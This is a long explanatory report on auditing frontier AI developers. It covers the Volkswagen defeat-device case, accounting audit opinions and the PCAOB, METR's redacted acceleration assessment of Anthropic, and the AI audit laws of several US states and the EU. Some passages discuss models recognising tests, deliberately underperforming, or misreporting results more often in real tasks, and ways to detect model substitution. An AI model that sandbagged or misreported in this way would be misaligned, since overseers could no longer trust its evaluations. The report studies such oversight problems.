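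### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University found that some diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. According to a timeline by the university's engine-emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the tests to show European lawmakers that diesels could have low emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the project award was about $69,000.

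For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues measured the emissions of three diesel cars with portable instruments. They checked the cars for fault codes, found none, and drove them on five routes in California, including a motorway, city traffic in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official test, in which a car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers, at a California Air Resources Board laboratory. The engineers used one of the laboratory sessions to confirm that the portable instruments were accurate.

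| Car, by type of emission control | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Lean NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the legal limit | About half the limit |
| Urea system, first car | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Urea system, second car | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

The road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts, which normally increase pollution, couldn't explain the difference. The first car that used urea to treat its exhaust was also driven nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. It met the limit on flat stretches in cruise control, so a test under only those conditions would have missed the problem.

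Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars and didn't accuse anyone of cheating. Their report didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* identifies those two as a Jetta and a Passat, and the third car as a BMW X5.

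The road tests revealed a problem but not its cause. In September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised an official test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. According to a US government notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used clues such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The test was easy to recognise because its procedure was the same every time.

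The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Within days of publicly accusing Volkswagen, the agency announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its testing.

Three cars were enough to expose the discrepancy because it was large and the same software ran in many cars. The engineers didn't need the software's code or Volkswagen's cooperation, since anyone could obtain a car and drive it. An AI auditor can similarly test a released model without the developer's permission, but not a model that the developer keeps internal.

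### Models that recognise tests and models outsiders never see

Writers on AI auditing have drawn on both of these older cases. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations resistant to deception, as well as assurance strong enough to support a treaty.

AI makes the problem harder in one respect, because a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will be more likely to deliberately perform badly on tests, which could make a dangerous ability look weak. An honest developer's tests would then mislead the developer as well as the auditor.

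The closest equivalent of an emissions road test is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour during real work. Suppose an AI agent misreports its results in 2 of 1,000 test tasks but in 30 of 1,000 similar tasks for the developer's staff. It may have recognised the tests, or the real tasks may have been harder. To find out which, the auditor could copy real tasks into the test with as few changes as possible. If the gap remained, difficulty would be an unlikely cause. However, a road test measures exhaust directly, while an AI auditor has to use the developer's records, which may be incomplete.

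Models that a developer uses only internally are like the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never visited. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where tests of public products can't detect them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release as a product. An auditor who had tested every OpenAI product before July would not have examined this model. The investigators couldn't query it afterwards because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

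An auditor should ask for a list of every model in use and check it against independent records. The auditor could draw a random sample of jobs from the company's computing clusters, identify the model used in each, and check whether it appears on the list. A sample of 300 jobs would probably include a model used in 1 percent of them, but it would probably miss a model that ran for a single afternoon.

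### Cryptographic proof of which model ran

After an audit, a developer could serve customers a different model from the one the auditor examined. Comparing the two models' answers might reveal a large change but miss a small one. Cryptography offers a stronger check, which begins by using a mathematical function called a hash to turn the billions of numbers that make up the audited model into a short code. Changing even one number produces a different code, and finding another model with the same code is practically impossible.

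The auditor records the fingerprint during the audit. If the developer later produces a file with the same fingerprint, the auditor knows that the developer still has the audited model, but not that the developer's servers are using it. There are two main ways to connect the fingerprint to a particular answer.

In the first, the developer supplies the answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the model with this fingerprint produced this answer to this question. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the model, so the developer can keep its trade secrets. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the developer's staff or hardware.

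The second method uses a special chip that measures the program and model it loads, runs them in a protected area and signs a statement of what it ran. This requires much less extra computing, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre. A leading model also runs on many chips at once, so the guarantee has to cover all of them.

Either method can show that an answer came from the audited model, but not that the model is safe. The fingerprint must also cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, because a developer could weaken those without altering the model. A proof about one answer also cannot show that the developer has no other models. The developer could supply valid certificates for every customer's question while its staff used a different model.

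Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet practical for routine use with the largest models. Researchers have produced them for much smaller language models, but creating a proof takes far more computation than producing the model's answer. Protected chips, which are already on sale, are closer to practical use. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials of the technology that their two highest assurance levels would need.

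An auditor could keep a sealed copy of the model, use it to rerun a random sample of customers' questions, and compare the answers with those in the developer's log. The developer would have to finalize the log before learning which questions the auditor would check. If it had used another model for 1 percent of the answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the auditor would still have to distinguish these differences from those caused by a substituted model. It would also have to make sure that the log was complete, perhaps by sending some questions as an ordinary customer and checking that they appeared.

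## What the published report lets a reader conclude

An auditor may spend months tracing records, drawing samples and interviewing staff, but most readers see only its report. What they can conclude depends on the kind of verdict the report gives and how much evidence the company lets the auditor publish.

### The verdicts accountants use

Accountants choose from a short list of standard conclusions. If a developer claims that its monitoring covers every AI agent working inside the company, an auditor can examine that claim at one of two levels of assurance under the IAASB's standards.

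For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a serious undetected error unlikely, then gives a direct opinion on the claim, for example that the monitoring covers every agent in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly questioning staff and looking for unusual figures, and writes only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest the claim is wrong. The auditor is more likely to miss a problem under limited assurance because it checks less, though both kinds of report can read like approval.

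If there is a problem, the auditor modifies its conclusion. How it does so depends on whether it found an error or lacked evidence, and on how widespread the problem is.

| | The problem affects one part of the claim | The problem affects the claim as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion: the monitoring covers every agent except those of one small team | Adverse opinion: the claim is false, because half the agents run unmonitored |
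| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the claim holds, except that the developer had no records for one office | Refusal to give an opinion: the developer wouldn't supply a list of its agents |

An auditor's refusal to give an opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion, doesn't show whether the claim is true. Readers who mistake it for an adverse opinion will treat a developer with poor records as one that made a false claim. It is more dangerous to take the refusal as a sign that there is no problem.

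None of these forms makes up for a weak criterion. PwC gave Facebook a clean opinion with "reasonable assurance", the higher level, but had measured the company against Facebook's own description of its privacy programme.

### Why AI reports rarely fit the standard forms

Many AI auditors answer an open question, such as how well a model can plan a cyberattack, rather than judge a claim against a criterion. They report a measurement and some discussion of it. A short test that finds no danger offers limited assurance at best, and unless the auditor says this explicitly, a reader may think the assurance is stronger.

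METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports do judge claims, but they don't match the standard forms either. METR agreed with the February report's conclusion for other reasons, but wrote that the report did not adequately support it. An accountant with other good evidence might well have given a clean opinion, and readers would not have learned that the company's argument was poor. In November METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which is weaker than an adverse opinion but much more informative than a refusal to give one.

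Readers can therefore learn more from a free-form report than from a standard opinion, as long as they can see its reasoning and evidence. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a test case because readers can't see most of its evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from AI doing research, and whether anything was likely to slow the improvement. Its staff worked on these questions from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which would come to roughly 140 working days.

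They interviewed about 15 key staff, on a wide range of subjects that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the answers used to grade them
- figures on computing power and on how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use it
- headcount, code output and spending on AI agents
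- staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own

Two Anthropic employees, who METR believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration, also spent a great deal of time helping METR. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR would have struggled to interpret the numbers without them, but it therefore learned how to interpret the data partly from the company it was assessing.

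Anthropic declined a small number of METR's requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An accountant would call that a scope limitation imposed by the client, and might refuse to give an opinion on the subject. Similarly, readers can tell from METR's disclosure that they shouldn't assume the split is satisfactory.

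### What the 1.9-fold estimate rests on

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so an analyst can compare how fast scores rose before and after a given date. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

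A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in 23 months at the old pace. Other methods of analysis give different results.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 |
| Its 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
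| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times | 20 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | 24, with 16 or 36 no surprise |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. If an index places its hardest tasks far apart in difficulty, solving a few more of them counts as a lot of progress. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

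METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would leave it largely intact.

The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, from The Indian Express, lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models.

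The unreleased models affect whether the acceleration looks lasting, as well as the size of the estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue from the released models alone that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An outsider can repeat the analysis for the released models, but the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from scores that Anthropic produced and METR did not reproduce. Any error in those scores would carry over into METR's result, even though METR did its own analysis. The sample tasks might have exposed a crude mistake in the grading, but probably not a subtle one.

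### METR's confidence in the role of AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, the most obvious alternative. It thought that other causes unrelated to AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026 it considered AI likely to account for most of the acceleration, though its figure of about 80 percent was a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty.

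In interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had removed the day or two it used to take to implement each one. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them. Even if the figure were accurate, the effect on the company could be much smaller. Suppose researchers spend half of a project on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its old time, so it is only about 1.85 times as fast.

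METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in computing power, data or new ideas for algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Not everyone on the team agreed about the acceleration itself, and METR presented the doubling as the view of most of the staff who worked on the project.

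### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than it has over the work of METR's embedded team. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

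METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better Anthropic has become at turning computing power into capable models), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know the speed of improvement on Anthropic's index and METR's opinion of its causes, but can't follow the steps that connect the two. METR's view of bottlenecks is even harder to assess, because it changed more than once and the public can't see why.

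Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply to METR that ETV Bharat printed. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic withheld the details of what drives the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

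The second reason is serious. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing ways to speed it up is a bad idea. This argument is stronger for withholding the details of a training method than for withholding a summary figure that competitors couldn't copy. Because the commercial and safety reasons support the same redactions, an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

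Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome verdict. METR wrote that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", and the private version of that report helps explain why. In public, Anthropic had said that the speed-up from AI was less than a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader of the public statement would have come away more certain than Anthropic was, and correcting that impression required an auditor who had read both versions.

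### Openness about the process and about the evidence

METR had prepared for disputes of this kind. *Our approach to risk assessment*, a policy it published on 14 October, separates openness about the process from openness about the evidence. An auditor is open about the process if it discloses what access it had, whether the company redacted anything, and whether the findings depend significantly on the redacted material. It is open about the evidence if it publishes enough for readers to judge the findings themselves.

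METR met the first standard in its acceleration assessment. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged both that it did not meet the second standard and that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Cotra (2026) had argued for the second standard in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in a personal capacity. She argued that the science of whether people could lose control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on expert verdicts alone. If the evidence is public, scientists who don't profit from faster development can reach their own conclusions and judge the auditors, which makes it much harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly auditor.

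Her other reason is that companies could learn from one another's safety practices, since they follow each other's work mostly through publications. McCandlish's defence is strongest on this point. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help competitors become safer, but explaining in detail why its research has sped up would help them speed up their own. Redaction is therefore easier to justify in a study of acceleration than in most safety audits.

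Investors can rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers because accounting rules define most of what counts as an error, many other auditors apply the same rules, and an audit firm that gets it wrong can face lawsuits and penalties. METR had no agreed method for measuring research acceleration and had to choose among several that gave different answers. Its readers therefore have less to rely on and need to see the evidence more than investors do.

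### How far disclosure repairs a redaction

Telling readers that evidence is missing stops them from taking the published part for the whole. It doesn't tell them how the missing part would change their minds. In terms of odds:

final odds = starting odds × effect of the published evidence × effect of the redacted evidence

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company's research has or hasn't doubled in speed, which is odds of 1 to 1. The published evidence is three times as likely if it has doubled as if it hasn't, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If the redacted evidence would multiply those odds by five, the correct figure is about 94 percent. If it would divide them by three, the correct figure is 50 percent. A reader who doesn't know about the redaction will settle on 75 percent, while a reader who knows about it will be less sure of that number but unable to work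 out a better one.

The auditor's verdict partly makes up for the hidden evidence, because the auditor weighed that evidence. How much it does so depends on how far the reader trusts the auditor. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Because the evidence is hidden, sceptical readers can't test whether the conflict affected the analysis, as they normally could. They can only judge whether the precaution sounds adequate.

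Readers also tend to guess what redacted passages contain. Zvi Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that its full case was stronger than the one it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to fit it together. A careful reader might be less sure of the doubling after reading the full report than after reading the public one.

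Disclosure works best when the auditor can report that little is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can weigh the evidence knowing that it is nearly complete. Because METR makes a similar statement in each report, readers can also easily see how the two differ.

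An auditor could go further by publishing two probabilities that its conclusion is correct, one based only on the published evidence and one based on all the evidence. If the first were 75 percent and the second 90 percent, readers would know that the hidden evidence had tripled the odds, from 3:1 to 9:1. They would learn which way that evidence points and how strongly, without learning any trade secrets. METR points out that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover, but a single probability would seldom reveal much.

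### Giving the full report to someone else

A second auditor could read all 100 pages and tell readers whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and METR commented on what the company had chosen to remove.

A second auditor reading the same file could catch some of the first auditor's misjudgments but would probably miss faults in the company's data. Suppose that out of 100 assessments like this one, 20 have wrong conclusions, 12 because the auditor misjudged the evidence and 8 because the company's data were faulty. If the second auditor catches half of the misjudgments and none of the faulty data, 14 wrong conclusions remain. To catch the faulty data, it would have to test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic would also have to trust another organisation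 with its secrets, and readers would want to know who had picked it. A simpler step would be for METR to publish the estimates of the team members who disagreed, since they have already seen all the material.

Another option is to delay publication until the secrets have lost their value. If Anthropic really makes two years of progress in one, its training methods of October 2026 may be of little use to competitors by late 2027. But by then the evidence will come too late to give much help to anyone deciding how to respond to the acceleration. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators working inside developers publish detailed reports at least quarterly. On that schedule, evidence released after a year would be about four reports late. Late release would still let outsiders check whether METR had judged well and decide how far to trust its next verdict. Anthropic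 could commit now to a release date for each redacted passage and to giving a written reason for any extension.

A regulator that received the evidence confidentially could act on it immediately, without competitors learning from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. Confidential delivery answers McCandlish's safety argument better than the other options do, provided the recipient can keep the report secret and has staff who understand the analysis. The public would still have to take the conclusion on trust, but it would be trusting a body that Anthropic didn't choose and that doesn't need Anthropic's permission to look again.

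## Laws and bodies that supervise the auditors

A regulator can inspect an auditor's files as well as its report, to check whether the work supports the conclusion. The United States has had a body that does this for financial audits since 2002, and researchers have measured what changed. Lawmakers have only begun to create anything similar for AI.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts from investors, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began to examine the company, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had lost its clients.

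The accounting profession had until then largely supervised itself. The big firms reviewed one another's quality controls, which gave each firm a reason to be lenient. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which came out within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and fees from listed companies and brokers fund it. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit US-listed companies, writes auditing standards, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing those companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Inspectors choose a selection of audits, read the working papers and question the staff.

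When inspectors criticise an audit firm's quality controls, the PCAOB keeps that part of its report confidential for a year and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. The listed company still pays its auditor, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

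### What the inspections changed

It is hard to tell whether inspections improve audits in the United States, because inspections began alongside many other reforms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) makes a better comparison, between foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect and those it could not. Both groups had to register with the PCAOB and follow its standards, but some governments refused to let American inspectors in, among them China and, for some years, France, Germany and Switzerland.

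Lamoreaux compared the two groups on three signs of a strict audit. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the next year. They also reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. He found no such differences before inspections began.

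The earlier years matter because the two groups of countries may always have differed. As an invented example, suppose the number of struggling clients that auditors warned about rose from 10 to 14 in every 100 in the open countries, and from 10 to 11 in the closed countries. The estimated effect of the inspections would be three extra warnings per 100 struggling clients, because warnings in the open countries would probably have risen by one without them.

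Governments did not refuse inspectors at random, so other things in those countries might have changed at the same time. Lamoreaux's measures are also indirect. An auditor who fears an inspector may warn about healthy clients as well as failing ones, and nobody repeated these audits as researchers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. His results are therefore better evidence of stricter auditing than of how many more errors auditors caught.

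Supervision also changed who did the auditing. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They were of lower quality than the auditors that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. Accounting had enough firms to absorb this loss, but AI has only a handful of specialist auditors, so rules that drove out even a few could leave some developers without one.

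China kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove companies with uninspected auditors from US stock exchanges, and two years later China let the inspectors in. They examined eight audits by two large firms and found that in seven of them the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the firms' average audit was probably better. But the firms had been signing opinions for years that the PCAOB could not check, and it gained access only after a threat to penalize their clients.

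Twenty years of inspections haven't made bad audits rare. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found inadequate evidence in 46 percent of the audits they examined, though these weren't a random sample either. Supervisors can also fail. KPMG, another of the largest firms, hired PCAOB employees who obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff improved the files before the inspections. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

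### Six questions for the AI rules

The PCAOB's history suggests what to look for in any law on AI audits. New York's law is not in the table because it does not require an audit.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited? | Nobody, but six companies have promised it | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Models of signatories that pose systemic risk, with two exceptions |
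| Against what criteria? | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The law and the developer's own safety framework | Methods the auditor proposes or recognised industry standards | The risks the code names and the developer's own limits for them |
| Who appoints the auditor? | The company | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What access is guaranteed? | None | All materials reasonably necessary | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Appropriate access, usually for at least 20 business days |
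| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody | Nobody | A state agency | Nobody licenses it, but the EU's AI Office can examine the developer's choice |
| What follows a failure? | No legal penalty | Fines on the developer | The auditor can lose its designation or registration | Possible fines on the developer under the EU's AI Act |

Under all the rules in the table, the developer chooses the auditor. The Gujarat trial, among other changes, took that choice away from the factory.

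### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 describes four layers of control. As Infosecurity Magazine summarises them, a company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The committee must also make sure that the company fixes any problems.

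The third layer covers whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what was intended, as Facebook did in PwC's assessments. The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules, testing methods or duty to publish. A company could receive a damning report, show it only to its directors and still meet all its commitments under the accord.

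President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no penalty and names no agency to supervise it, though according to its text it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Its best feature is the board committee, because directors who have read an auditor's warning can't easily claim afterwards that nobody told them.

### Illinois requires audits but doesn't supervise auditors

Illinois passed the first American law that requires AI developers to have a safety audit. The state senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the house passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

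The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

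The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section, which includes following its own safety framework. The developer still writes the thresholds in that framework. If it changes them materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a rewrite like Anthropic's in August would at least need a public explanation. The Act also requires "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, such standards cover how to plan the work and document the evidence, but they can't specify how many dangerous actions a monitoring system has to catch.

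Under the Act, the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff, so an auditor that wants to do either will have to argue that it counts as necessary material.

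Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply, so the law gives no regulator confidential access to the full text.

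The Act forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. The wording isn't limited to public statements, so it would seem to cover what a manager tells the auditor in a private meeting. This addresses a weakness of voluntary audits, in which a developer may face no penalty for giving an auditor a false assurance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which protects an honest manager working from a bad summary.

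The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues put the price of their second-level audit at $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped such an audit might pay no more in its first fine than it had saved. The maximum first fine would be 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold, which would probably worry more about bad publicity.

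All these penalties apply to developers. The Act requires auditors to be competent, but it doesn't provide for registering them, inspecting their files or punishing an auditor that approves everything. A developer could look for a lenient auditor, and the state would have only the published report to judge that auditor by.

An annual audit cycle is also slow for this industry. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, a developer would release about three models between annual audits.

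### California supervises auditors but requires no audit

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills, one of which regulates AI auditors. That bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 unless they register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon, done at a developer's invitation, may not count.

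Registered auditors may not examine their own work or take on an audit when another business interest would compromise them, but they may accept an ordinary fee. They may not assign anyone who held a responsible job at the developer in the audited area within the past 12 months. Their reports must list anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. This would legally require the kind of disclosure that SecureBio made voluntarily about Astra.

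The legislature weakened one rule before passing the law. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer a few days later.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and firms must not punish employees who do so. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Accountants instead follow their own professional standards and answer to the state accountancy board. This supervision depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it, whereas the PCAOB sends inspectors whether or not anyone has complained. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years, so the files would be available if California decided to inspect them.

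The other law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives in full, creates a voluntary seal of quality for auditors, and developers don't have to hire an auditor that holds it. By January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant has the expertise and independence to qualify.

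An earlier version of the law gave the state a larger role. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a commission that would have written the standards for assessing AI systems. Under the enacted law, two designated organizations could examine the same model with different methods and both comply.

Neither state's law seems to cover what the other's leaves out. California asks auditors which California laws they work under, so an auditor checking compliance with the Illinois law would probably not need to register in California. Illinois audits also begin a year before California's registry opens.

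### New York left the audit out

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and report to the attorney general every year. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not include that requirement.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers will instead have to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. A developer could lawfully report no outside involvement. The law firm Akerman finds that neither New York nor California yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

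New York has an institution that could supervise auditors later. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The department has long supervised banks and insurers. A bill introduced in May would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026).

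### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

Europe's binding law, the AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them but accepts internal testing. Developers can also sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for each serious risk it covers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, in addition to their own tests. Press accounts sometimes describe outside evaluation in Europe as only a recommendation, which is wrong for developers that have signed the code.

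The commitment has two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no new kinds of danger and have no known difference that would make it riskier.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

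A signatory releasing its most capable model yet should therefore nearly always need outside evaluators before launch, unless none are available. If it uses none, it has to justify this in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. The exception for unavailable evaluators could become important, because a dozen developers may try to hire the same few biology specialists in the same month. A developer might also offer terms so poor that nobody accepts them, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether the developer had genuinely searched.

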